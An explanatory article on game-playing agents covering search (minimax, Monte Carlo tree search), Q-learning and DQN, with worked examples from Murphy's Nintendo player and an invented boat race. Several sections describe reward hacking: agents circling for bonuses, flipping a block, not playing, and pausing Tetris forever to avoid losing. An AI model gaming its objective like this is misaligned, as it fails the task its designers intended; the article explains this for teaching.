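# Game-playing agents that maximise points: search, learning and unintended strategies

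## Games as states, moves and points

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses moves in a game. Designers build or train many such agents to collect as many points as possible, with points as the only measure of success. Some agents search through what could follow from each available move. Others learn from large amounts of past play which moves tend to earn points, and strong programs often combine the two methods. Either kind of agent can reach a high score in a way its designer did not want, for instance by circling to collect bonuses in a race instead of finishing it. Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical feedback.

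### States and moves

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state and chooses a move, then receives a numerical reward and a new state. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which in a game means the rules, the opponent, the level and the score counter.

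The *state* of a game is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. In chess, this includes the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and whether the kings may still castle. In a console game, the state is stored in the machine's memory, processor and graphics chip. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a console with 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. In Super Mario Bros., one of those bytes holds the number of lives Mario has left, and another holds the world he is in. The full state determines what any sequence of button presses will lead to, so an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer, can return to a saved state, receive the same presses and produce exactly the same play.

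A screenshot contains less information than the game's state. For example, a still image of a ball in mid-air does not show which way the ball is moving. Agents that learn from the screen therefore often receive several recent frames at once. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the three most common ways of preparing the input from Atari games.

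A *move*, which researchers often call an "action", is whatever the agent can choose at one step. In chess it is a legal move. In a console game it is the set of buttons the agent holds down during one frame. The NES shows about 60 frames a second. The NES controller has eight buttons, each either up or down, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible moves in every frame. The joystick of the older Atari 2600 has nine positions, counting the centre, and one button, which makes 18 possible moves.

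### How fast the tree grows

Each possible move leads to a new state, which offers its own moves. The *game tree* is the full set of these branching futures. On the NES, two frames allow 65,536 different sequences of moves, and three frames allow nearly 17 million. Murphy's emulator took about half a millisecond to compute one frame. At that speed, and ignoring the time needed to restore saved states, a program that tried every sequence would need more than two hours to examine the next three frames, which is a twentieth of a second of play. Examining four frames would take 25 days.

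By the usual estimates, a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, and games last roughly 80 and 150 moves respectively, counting each player's turn as one move. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) calculated the corresponding number for one second of Atari play.

| Game | Choices per move | Moves ahead | Possible sequences |
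|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 2600 | 18 | 60 (one second) | about 10⁷⁵ |
| Chess | about 35 | 80 (a whole game) | about 10¹²³ |
| NES | 256 | 60 (one second) | about 10¹⁴⁴ |
| Go | about 250 | 150 (a whole game) | about 10³⁶⁰ |

These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because many of the sequences they count have the same result. In the Atari shooter Beam Rider, pushing the joystick down does nothing, and one of the search programs used by Bellemare and colleagues merged moves that led to identical states. Murphy remarks that human players almost never press left and right together, and hold the jump button for 10 to 20 frames at a time. A designer can also let the agent choose less often. The Atari agents of Bellemare and colleagues picked a move every five frames, or 12 times a second, which reduces one second of play to 18¹², or about 10¹⁵, sequences. That is still far too many to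 try between moves, so any practical agent has to leave nearly all of the tree unexamined. The methods for choosing moves differ largely in which parts they skip.

### Rewards and what they add up to

The *reward* is the number the agent receives after a move. For chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move that doesn't end the game. In an Atari game, the reward is usually the change in the score since the previous frame, so an agent that hits a 20-point target receives 20 at that moment and 0 whenever the score doesn't change.

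An agent that chose moves only by the next reward would play very badly. Murphy tried something close to this. His program measured progress by whether certain values in the console's memory, often including the game's score, were rising. It had picked out those values from a recording of a human player. The first version tested all 256 inputs for the next frame and kept whichever looked best by this measure. Mario at best twitched in place, largely because a single frame of input rarely affects progress on the next frame.

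What the agent should maximise is therefore the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, where an episode is one play of the game from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here G is the return, R₁ is the reward that follows the next move, R₂ the reward after that, and so on. If 100 points arrive with the tenth move from now, they add about 91 to the return with γ = 0.99 and about 39 with γ = 0.9. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. If γ is 1, the return is the plain total of the rewards, which works well as long as the game must end. In an endless game that paid one point per move, the plain total would be infinite, but with γ = 0.99 the return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

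The designer chooses γ, which is not a property of the game. Machado and colleagues note that Atari researchers commonly train agents to maximise a discounted return but compare them by their undiscounted score. Researchers still use discounting in training because it generally produces agents that score better.

A *policy* is the rule or network that gives the agent's move in each state. "Always hold right" is a policy for Super Mario Bros., though a poor one. A neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a probability for each combination of buttons is also a policy.

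The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there under a given policy. If a chess program wins 60% of the time from a certain position, draws 30% and loses 10%, then with the rewards above and no discounting, the position has a value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for that program. The same position would have a lower value for a weaker program, which would win from it less often. The value of a move in a state is the return that the agent can expect if it makes that move and follows its policy afterwards.

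Reward and value can differ widely. Murphy describes Mario in the middle of a jump that is too short to clear a pit. Mario has not yet lost a life and the measures of progress still look good, but no combination of buttons will save him. The value of this state is low well before any number on the screen changes, and a competent agent has to predict this before it jumps.

The notation is fairly standard. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that covers everything from small grid puzzles to language models that reason, uses *s* for a state, *a* for a move, *r* for a reward, π for a policy, *V* for the value of a state and *Q* for the value of a move.

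### Why researchers use games, and why they use the score

Games suit this kind of research because emulators can run them quickly. The Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare and colleagues built around an Atari 2600 emulator, could produce up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console. A program can also restart a game thousands of times, or save it at an interesting moment and try several continuations.

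Commercial video games can also make testing fairer, because a researcher who invents both the test and the agent may unintentionally design the test to favour the agent. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, so they looked for varied tasks that posed interesting problems and that somebody else had designed. Commercial video games met these conditions. The Atari 2600 alone had more than 500, written to challenge people by companies with no stake in anybody's algorithm.

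Those games also came with a score. For each game, the software needs to find only the running score and whether play has ended, which makes every game a reinforcement-learning problem with the same interface. Nobody has to define good play in Seaquest. In 2017, Machado and colleagues called the score the most common measure of an agent's performance. They used it themselves, but warned that a high score is not in itself a sign of progress in AI. They observed that in some games, agents can maximise the score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game.

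Agents often learn from a modified version of the score. Point values vary enormously between games, which makes it hard to train agents on many games with the same settings, so nearly all Atari agents rescale them. One well-known method keeps only the sign of each reward, so that every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. An agent trained this way receives the same reward for hitting a target worth 10 points as for one worth 1,000.

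### The score and the intended task

Reinforcement learning rests on what *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable number exists, not that the score in an Atari game is that number.

The *intended task* is what the designer wants done, whether or not the points capture it. A *proxy reward* is a measurable reward that the designer uses in place of the intended task. The proxy often works well enough, since good play and high scores usually go together, but the early Atari experiments already contained exceptions. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, Bellemare and colleagues found that a policy of doing nothing beat all of their learning agents, because an agent that in effect does not play never loses a point.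 This policy avoids negative rewards but fails at the intended task of playing the game well.

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that fails the intended task, and an *exploit* is a particular strategy for doing so. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the name for the same behaviour, in which an agent meets the objective as written without achieving the outcome the designer intended. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly hard, and the agent instead turned it upside down, which raised its bottom face. Theorists have since formally defined when a reward can be hacked, but the informal definition is enough to recognise a case.

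The definition depends on somebody's intention, so the same play can be a success for one purpose and a failure for another. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a clever loophole is good news for a researcher testing whether a learning algorithm can find high-scoring strategies. The same loophole is a defect for someone who wants the blocks stacked. Surprise doesn't show whether a strategy is a defect either. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with a move against the champion Lee Sedol, and it was a fine move because the designers wanted the program to win. Krakovna and colleagues place such inventions and the flipped block on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. In practice, judging an agent's play requires knowing what the designer wanted, which can't be learned from the score alone.

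Behind all this lies Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### The lagoon race

A small invented game, the *lagoon race*, has just enough in it to show the problem. A boat stands at the exit of a lagoon and can do one of two things:

- **Lap the lagoon.** This takes 30 steps and brings the boat back to the exit. On the last step the boat receives 30 points for the bonuses it has picked up, and the bonuses then reappear.
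- **Run to the finish.** This takes 200 steps and pays nothing on the way. On the last step the boat receives a bonus of B points, and the game ends.

The game has no opponents, no accidents and no other choices. The designer's intended task is for the boat to finish the race, and the points are the proxy reward. The game is a simplified version of CoastRunners, a real boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets.

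If the game has no clock, the boat returns to the same state after every lap, because nothing that affects the future has changed. If there is a time limit, the state also includes the number of steps remaining, so being at the exit with 1,000 steps left is a different state from being there with 150, when the finish is already out of reach. The designer still has to choose the size of B, the discount factor, and the rule, if any, that stops a boat that never heads for the finish.

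## Choosing a move by searching ahead

A program that searches chooses a move by working out what could follow from it. It needs a way to compute the next state from the current state and a move. In chess, the rules provide this, and in a console game, the emulator does. The program can examine only a small part of the game tree, so its choice depends on how it combines the outcomes it has examined and on what it assumes about the rest.

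### Backing values up

The current state is the root of the tree, and the states where the search stops are its leaves. Suppose a program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program stops searching there and scores the four resulting positions, with higher scores better for the program. The replies to A lead to scores of 3 and 9, and the replies to B lead to 5 and 6.

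*Minimax* search assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. A is then worth 3 and B is worth 5, so the program plays B. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this calculation level by level from the leaves to the root, taking the highest value wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. Researchers call this *backing up* the values. The program can often skip part of the tree. Once it has found that B is worth 5 and that one reply to A leads to 3, it can ignore the other reply to A, because A can't be worth more than 3. Minimax with this shortcut is called *alpha-beta search*.

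If a coin toss, instead of an opponent, decided what happened next, A would be worth 6, the average of 3 and 9, and B would be worth 5.5, so the program should play A. *Expectimax* search handles dice and shuffled cards this way, weighting each outcome by its probability. In a game with one player and no chance, such as the lagoon race, the program takes the highest value at every level.

A search that reached the end of every possible game could use the final results as its scores. Practical searches stop much earlier, often after a fixed number of moves, and use a value function to estimate how the game would turn out from there. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, note that decades of research had produced reliable value functions for chess. Nobody had found one for Go at the time, and minimax played Go much less well than chess.

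In a game with a running score, the simplest estimate is the number of points collected before the cut-off, so a reward one step later has no influence on the choice. Researchers call the resulting mistakes *horizon effects*, and Bellemare and colleagues warn that they are significant in Atari games, where rewards are often far apart. In Seaquest, the player has to pick up a swimmer and return to the surface before running out of air, which takes much longer than a second. One of Bellemare and colleagues' search programs examined every state one move ahead, then every state two moves ahead, and so on until it reached a limit on the number of states. Unless it merges identical states, such a program has to examine more than 110,000 states to cover four moves, or a third of a second of play.

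A program can search further ahead by being more selective about which states it explores. *Planning for Novelty* (2021) describes a search that discards states containing nothing it hasn't already seen, which allows it to reach distant rewards. It did better than UCT, a standard method explained below, in 31 of 54 Atari games and worse in 19. A refined version that also considered each state's accumulated reward beat UCT in 44 of 53 games.

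### Rollouts

A program can also judge a state by playing on from it. A *rollout* is one simulated continuation, often with random moves, to the end of the game or a cut-off. The average result of many rollouts estimates the state's value without requiring expert knowledge of the game. The simplest program of this kind runs the same number of rollouts after each available move and plays the move with the best average. According to Browne and colleagues, programs using this approach reached world-champion level in bridge and Scrabble.

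A serious weakness of random rollouts is that they assume a random opponent. Suppose that after move A the opponent has 30 replies. One of them wins the game for the opponent at once, and after each of the other 29 the program wins 80% of its rollouts. The average for A is then about 0.77, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so the program chooses A over a move B that wins 60% of rollouts whatever the opponent replies. A is the wrong choice because any competent opponent will find the winning reply. More rollouts don't correct the error, since they only estimate the same averages more precisely.

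### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* deals with this problem by storing the results of rollouts in a tree and using them to decide where to look next. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Select: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a state with a move it hasn't tried.
2. Expand: it tries that move and adds the resulting state to the tree.
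3. Simulate: it runs a rollout from the new state.
4. Back up: it adds the result to the record of every state on the path back to the root.

The program repeats these steps until it runs out of time. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed what became the most popular rule for the first step. Their method, UCT (Upper Confidence Bounds applied to Trees), treats each state like a row of slot machines. A gambler who wants to find the best machine has to play the ones that have paid well so far, but also has to keep trying the others in case their early results were bad luck. UCT selects the move with the highest value of

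mean value + c·√(ln N / n)

The mean value is the average result of the iterations that went through this move. N is the number of times the program has visited the current state, n is the number of times it has chosen this move there, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is large for moves the program has rarely tried. The program treats an untried move as infinitely good, so it tries every move once before it repeats any.

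The constant c sets how much the program explores. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives √2 as the usual setting, while the encyclopedia entry *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* suggests finding a value by experiment and mentions 0.4 as an example. Both settings assume average results between 0 and 1. If a game's returns ran into the thousands, the second term would be too small to matter and the program would hardly explore. A designer using UCT therefore has to rescale the returns, for instance by dividing each one by the lookahead length times the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward.

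Suppose the program has three moves, A, B and C, with c = √2 and results of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It tries each move once and wins only the rollout after A. The next few iterations could go as follows:

| Iterations so far | A: wins/visits, UCT score | B: wins/visits, UCT score | C: wins/visits, UCT score | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/1, 2.48 | 0/1, 1.48 | 0/1, 1.48 | A |
| 4 | 1/2, 1.68 | 0/1, 1.67 | 0/1, 1.67 | A |
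| 5 | 1/3, 1.37 | 0/1, 1.79 | 0/1, 1.79 | B, at random |
| 6 | 1/3, 1.43 | 1/2, 1.84 | 0/1, 1.89 | C |

In the fourth iteration, the program selects A, adds one of the opponent's replies to the tree and loses the rollout from there. A still has the highest score by a tiny margin, so the program selects it again, adds a second reply and loses again. B and C now tie for the highest score even though neither has won, because the program has tried each only once. It picks B at random and wins. It then selects C, which has the worst record but the fewest visits.

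On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so it most often tries the replies that are worst for itself. In the example with 30 replies, it soon finds the one that makes it lose and keeps returning to it, so the average for the program's move falls towards 0. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root approaches zero as the number of iterations grows. They also tested UCT on two types of artificial game tree, one with two moves per position and 20 levels, the other with eight moves and eight levels. UCT stopped making mistakes after examining about as many leaves as alpha-beta search did, while rollouts with uniformly random moves still led to wrong choices a significant share of the time.

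When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has visited most often. It could also play the one with the highest average, which is usually the same move. Browne and colleagues report that the Go program Erica kept searching whenever the two differed, and that this raised its win rate against another program, GNU Go, from 47% to 55%.

UCT is weaker in games with many traps, meaning positions from which a player loses within a few moves. Traps are common in chess and fairly rare in Go, which may partly explain why the method helped Go programs more. AlphaZero later replaced the rollouts with a trained neural network's estimates, and MuZero also learned the simulator it searches in.

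### The lagoon race with a limited lookahead

The lagoon race is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the program adds up all the points within its lookahead, without discounting later ones, and ignores any points beyond it.

With a lookahead of 100 steps, the program can fit in three laps, which end at steps 30, 60 and 90 and earn 90 points in total. The finish is 200 steps away, so racing appears to score nothing. The boat therefore laps the lagoon whether the finishing bonus B is 100 points or a million, and it makes the same choice each time it returns to the exit.

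With a lookahead of 250 steps, the finish is within range. The program can fit in eight laps, for 240 points. It can also go straight to the finish for B points, or do one lap and then finish, which takes 230 steps and scores 30 + B. Two laps and the finish would take 260 steps, which is too many. If B is above 210, the best plan is one more lap and then the finish.

A boat that carried out this whole plan would complete the race. However, search programs normally search again before each decision. After the lap, the boat is back at the exit in the same state as before, so when the program looks 250 steps ahead again, it makes the same plan and the boat does another lap. This keeps repeating, so the boat never finishes the race, even though every plan ends at the finish line.

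With B set at 300, the outcome depends on the lookahead in an odd way:

| Lookahead | Best plan | Points in the plan | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | Three laps | 90 | Laps forever |
| 220 steps | Finish at once | 300 | Finishes |
| 250 steps | One lap, then finish | 330 | Laps forever |
| 400 steps | Six laps, then finish | 480 | Laps forever |

The boat finishes only if the program looks between 200 and 229 steps ahead. Searching further ahead is usually an improvement, but here a lookahead of 230 steps or more keeps the boat from finishing, because it leaves room for at least one lap before the finish and the program always takes that lap.

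Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, analysed this kind of failure in general. In their example, an agent can stop at any time and collect a reward that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. If the agent considers only two steps at a time, waiting one more step always looks better than stopping, so it waits forever and receives nothing. Lattimore and Hutter call such an agent *time-inconsistent*, because it makes plans that it later abandons. They note that game programs commonly use a fixed lookahead, but that serious cases seem rare in practice, presumably because most strategic games don't reward players in this way. That explanation fits chess, where the reward comes once, at the end, but applies less clearly to games in which the player can collect points repeatedly before finishing.

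Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, produced the same pattern with an actual tree-search agent. At every step the agent could take 4 points immediately, or work towards a reward of 1,000 points that required choosing the other action six times in a row. Over 200 steps, always working towards the large reward earned 33,000 points, and always taking the small one earned 792. In one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once and then work towards the large one. Because it made the same plan again at the next step, it kept taking the small reward and ended with 792 points. The cause was an unusual type of discounting, in which the relative weight of two rewards changes as they come closer. The search looked ten steps ahead, far enough to find the large reward. With the standard discount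 factor γ, Lamont and colleagues found no abandoned plans in any run.

Lattimore and Hutter show that a fixed end date also removes the inconsistency. Suppose the lagoon race stops after 1,000 steps and the program searches ahead to that point. If B is above 210, the best plan at the start is to do 26 laps and then finish. After the first lap, the best plan is to do the remaining 25 and then finish, and so on until the boat heads for the line.

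Few programs can search that far. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that for most realistic discount factors, rewards still matter well beyond the depth that Monte Carlo tree search can feasibly search. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one.

### Murphy's Nintendo player

Murphy's 2013 system is a good case for studying search in real games because he described in detail how it worked, including the versions that failed. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, a talk summary, he explains that one program infers what counts as "winning" from a human's play, and a second program searches for the button presses that win the most.

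The first program receives a short recording of a human player, which for Super Mario Bros. was about 4,000 frames, or just over a minute. It searches for lists of memory bytes that tend to rise during play, with the first byte in each list counting most. In Super Mario Bros., one such list is the world number followed by the level number. Going from World 1-4 to World 2-1 counts as progress because the world number rises, even though the level number falls. The program builds many lists from different parts of the recording and gives more weight to those that rose most between the start and end of the recording. Together, the weighted lists form the objective, a proxy reward that the program infers without being given the locations of the bytes that hold the score or Mario's position.

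The second program plays the game. After the one-frame version failed, Murphy had it choose between ten-frame sequences cut from the human recording, but this worked little better than choosing among them at random. Jumping over a tall pipe requires holding the jump button for 40 to 50 frames, so the program would have to pick the right sequence four or five times in a row, judging each one only by its immediate effect. It also couldn't avoid dangers such as the doomed jump over a pit, because the memory hardly changes until the game puts Mario back at a checkpoint.

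Murphy therefore added rollouts of 300 to 500 frames. At first he judged a state partly by the worst result among several rollouts, and Mario began to jump cleanly over enemies but hesitated in front of pits. Murphy later concluded that using the worst result was a mistake. It makes sense in minimax, where an opponent can force a bad outcome, but this program can choose a better sequence of button presses when it has one.

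In its final form, the program keeps 40 possible futures in memory. Each is a sequence of button presses between 50 and 800 frames long, or roughly one to 13 seconds. In each round, the program:

1. takes the first ten frames of every future as candidates for the next move;
2. plays each candidate in the emulator and then tries all the futures from the state it leads to;
3. commits to the candidate with the best results, counting only the futures in which the objective improved;
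4. drops the five worst futures, replaces seven others with altered copies of the best one, and extends the rest with further sequences.

Keeping the futures is important because the emulator always responds to the same presses in the same way. If the program finds a rare sequence that gets Mario past an obstacle, it can follow that sequence exactly instead of searching for it again. With this method, a fast desktop computer needed about an hour to produce 16 seconds of play. Murphy also needed some knowledge of the game to choose the maximum length of the futures, because the program couldn't properly avoid death if they ended before Mario reappeared after dying.

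The program searches to choose its moves, ten frames at a time. It infers its objective from a recording and adjusts its search while it plays. It does not learn by reinforcement, because it does not use the rewards it receives to train a policy or an estimate of the value of states.

The program gave more weight to button sequences that seemed to produce progress and used them more often in new futures. In some runs during development, however, the sequence "press no buttons" took over until all 40 futures consisted of waiting. The objective included bytes that count frames or track the position in the music, and these usually rise while Mario stands still. To prevent this, Murphy limited the weight any sequence could gain and always kept some futures random.

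### The coin ledge

World 1-2 of Super Mario Bros. has a dead-end ledge with four coins. The way forward is below, where there are enemies. Coins add to the score, so most early versions of the program made Mario jump onto the ledge, where he kept jumping against the wall until time ran out. Moving down looked bad in the short run, while the frame counter, the music position and a bug that scrolled the screen slightly all registered as progress.

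This looked like a lookahead problem, and Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on it. He added a procedure that went back several hundred frames and tried to improve the recent play, for example by swapping left and right, but it didn't help. In another attempt he increased the number of futures to 50 and ran the program for about a thousand hours of processor time, but Mario still collected the coins and died when time ran out.

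While writing the paper, Murphy found an error in how the program weighted its lists of bytes. The program had counted a high value at the start of the recording as progress, so lists that started high and then fell could receive too much weight. After he corrected this, Mario collected the coins, jumped down almost immediately and completed the level at the first attempt. The new version succeeded every time, but Murphy had tried it on the level only about three times when he published. He concluded that the objective needed more work than the search, and that a simpler search might be enough.

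At the start of World 1-3, Mario jumped straight into a pit. Murphy believes this was the best of the available futures according to the objective. Dying moved Mario back by only one screen, and the number of lives was not part of the objective.

### Other games and the paused Tetris

Murphy ran the program on other games with the settings he had developed for Super Mario Bros. and reported the first attempt at each. Some results were good. The program completed several levels of Hudson's Adventure Island, a similar game of running and jumping, and got further in Bubble Bobble than the human recording. In Super Mario Bros., it also used a bug that lets Mario defeat any enemy he touches while moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. By bouncing off an enemy in this way, Mario reached a platform he would otherwise have missed.

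Other failures had different causes. Pac-Man dodged the ghosts very precisely but ended up so far from the last 13 dots that none of the futures reached them. With no points in range, he ran into the ghosts. Bellemare and colleagues describe the same kind of horizon effect. In The Karate Kid, a player wins by reducing the opponent's health, but the objective could only contain values that go up. The character reached the final fight and lost. Color a Dinosaur, a colouring program for children, has nothing to win, and the play looked random.

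The program paused two of the games. The recordings included presses of the start button, which is needed to get through the menus but also pauses the game. In Bubble Bobble, the program paused for about a thousand frames when its character was on its last life and in trouble. While paused, it used up its bad futures and generated new ones until it found a good one, then resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy suspects that pausing looked like modest progress because values such as the music position kept rising.

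In Tetris, the player arranges falling pieces into complete rows, which then disappear, and the game ends when the pieces reach the top. The program placed pieces worse than random play would and completed no rows. Murphy suggests this was because the game gives a few points for each piece that lands, so stacking pieces quickly looked like progress. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused it and never resumed.

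The program found the pause by searching ahead. With the stack at the top, playing on meant losing within the lookahead, whereas in a paused game the next piece never landed. Pausing didn't increase the Tetris score, and the program had not learned to do it from earlier defeats.

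## Learning from play which moves pay

Many agents can't search ahead as Murphy's program did, because they have no copy of the game to rewind or because searching would take too long. They can still play the game many times and learn from the results which moves tend to lead to more points. A *model-free* agent does this by estimating what each move is worth, without working out how the game responds to its moves.

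### The Bellman equation and Q-learning

Suppose an agent already knew the value of every move in the next state, assuming the best possible play from then on. It could find the value of its current move by adding the reward for that move to the discounted value of the best move that follows. This relation is the *Bellman equation*, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

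Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current state, a the move, r the reward that follows, s′ the next state and a′ any move available there. The asterisk means that the agent plays as well as possible afterwards, "max" picks the best of the next moves, and E is the average over chance outcomes. An agent that knew Q* could take the move with the highest value without searching.

A real agent starts with guesses and corrects them as it plays. After each move, *Q-learning* makes this update:

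Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The first two terms in the brackets make up the target, a new estimate of the move's value that includes the reward the agent has just received. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. With α = 0.5, it moves halfway. In a game small enough for a table of values, the estimates approach Q* if the agent keeps trying every move in every state and gradually lowers α.

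### The lagoon race, learned

In the lagoon race, let γ be 0.99 per step, α be 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. A 30-point lap takes 30 steps, so if the whole lap counts as a single choice, everything that follows it is multiplied by 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. (This discounts the points for one step more than the formula for the return does, which simplifies the arithmetic and lowers the results by 1%.)

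After the first lap, the target is 0.74 × 30 = 22.2, and the estimate moves halfway there, to 11.1. The boat is now back at the exit, where the best available move has an estimated value of 11.1. The target for the second lap is therefore 0.74 × (30 + 11.1) = 30.4, and the estimate rises to 20.7.

| Laps completed | Target | New estimate for lapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 20.7 |
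| 3 | 37.5 | 29.1 |
| 10 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| Many | 85.2 | 85.2 |

The estimate settles at about 85, the value of lapping forever. The finishing bonus B does not appear in this calculation because it can affect the estimates only after the boat has crossed the finish line. After the first lap, lapping has an estimate of 11.1 and the untried finish still has 0, so a boat that always takes the move with the highest estimate will never try the finish.

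Agents therefore need *exploration*, or trying moves that don't currently look best. A simple method is *ε-greedy*, in which the agent makes a random move with a small probability ε and otherwise makes the move with the highest estimate. This would soon be enough if running to the finish were a single choice. But most game-playing agents have to choose again every fraction of a second. Suppose a lap completes itself once the boat has started it, but the boat can turn back at any of the 200 steps to the finish. If it chose at random between going on and turning back at each step, it would reach the line about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. In practice, it would never learn that B existed.

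### The best-scoring play, or the best play found so far

A boat may lap forever because of how the points are set or because of what it has failed to learn. Over 200 steps, discounting multiplies the finishing bonus, B, by 0.134. Lapping is worth 85 at the exit. If B is 300, finishing is worth only 40 there, so lapping scores best and the designer needs to change the points. If B is 1,000, finishing is worth 134, so the points already favour the intended task, but the boat has never found the better-scoring play.

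The two boats behave identically but may need different fixes. More exploration would not stop the first boat from lapping, because lapping does earn it the higher return. Raising B would not change the second boat's behaviour, because it never receives B. To tell which case applies, the designer can steer the boat over the line by hand and compare the return with that of lapping.

Human scores can also show that an agent missed a better strategy. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepMind's program MuZero beat human testers in most of the 57 Atari games it was tested on. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, MuZero averaged 0 points and the human testers averaged 4,753. A higher human score doesn't always prove that an agent missed a better strategy, because agents usually maximise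 a discounted return and not the score itself. But an agent that collects nothing would have improved its return by collecting any points.

Tennis is a less obvious case. MuZero averaged exactly 0, the same score an agent gets by not playing, and not playing had beaten the early Atari agents in this game. The published scores don't show how MuZero got 0, but better play was possible, since an earlier agent called Ape-X averaged 24.

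A designer can sometimes get round the exploration problem by choosing where training starts. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started an agent from points that people had reached in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and reported substantial improvements over earlier learning methods. In the lagoon race, a boat that started ten steps from the line and moved at random would finish about once in 1,000 attempts. The boat could then learn from progressively earlier starting points.

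### Which moves earned the reward

An agent that receives a reward still has to work out which of its earlier moves led to it. This is called the *credit assignment* problem. Mnih and colleagues note that the delay between a move and its reward can be thousands of steps.

Q-learning passes the credit back one step at a time. The first time the boat crosses the line, only the estimate for its last move changes. On the next crossing, the estimate for the move before that rises too, because that move now leads to a state with a higher estimate. If the agent updates each move's estimate once, as it makes the move, B doesn't affect the estimate at the exit until the 200th crossing. Agents can speed this up by adding several real rewards together before relying on an estimate. In Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues added ten rewards.

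*Policy gradient* methods assign credit differently. They change the policy directly, making the moves of high-return episodes more likely and those of low-return episodes less likely. For each move in an episode, the basic update is

θ ← θ + α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, G is the return and b is a typical return for comparison. The last term is the direction in which to change θ so that the policy chooses move a more often in state s. If G is above b, the move becomes more likely, and if G is below b, it becomes less likely.

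Suppose the lagoon race stops after 300 steps, B is 1,000 and the boat finishes in one episode out of ten. Without discounting, a finishing episode returns 1,000, an episode of ten laps returns 300, and the average is 370. So each move in the finishing episode gets a push of +630, and each move in a lapping episode gets −70. This method is crude because a blunder on the way to the finish gets the same push as the moves that made up for it. Blunders are more common in poor episodes, so these errors tend to average out, but this can take a great many games.

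Policy gradients still need exploration. If the boat never finishes, every episode's return G is 300, and so is the average b. G − b is then 0 for every move, so the policy stops changing.

### The Deep Q-Network

A table with an entry for every move in every state is practical for a toy game but not for Atari, where nearly every screen is new. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind replaced the table with a neural network. Their Deep Q-Network, or DQN, took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and produced an estimate for every available move at once. Training adjusted the network to bring its estimate for the chosen move closer to the Q-learning target.

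Many researchers doubted that this would work. TD-Gammon, a program that learned using a neural network, had mastered backgammon two decades earlier, but similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers had been less successful. Other researchers had shown that combining Q-learning with a neural network can make the estimates grow without limit. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, recalls that people generally considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many students' theses had confirmed this.

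Learning from play is difficult partly because an agent's policy determines what experience it collects. If moving left looks best, most new experience comes from the left of the screen, which can reinforce a mistaken preference. Mnih and colleagues reduced this problem with *experience replay*. The program stored the last million frames of play and trained on random samples from them, so each update mixed experience from many moments. It could also learn from the same experience several times.

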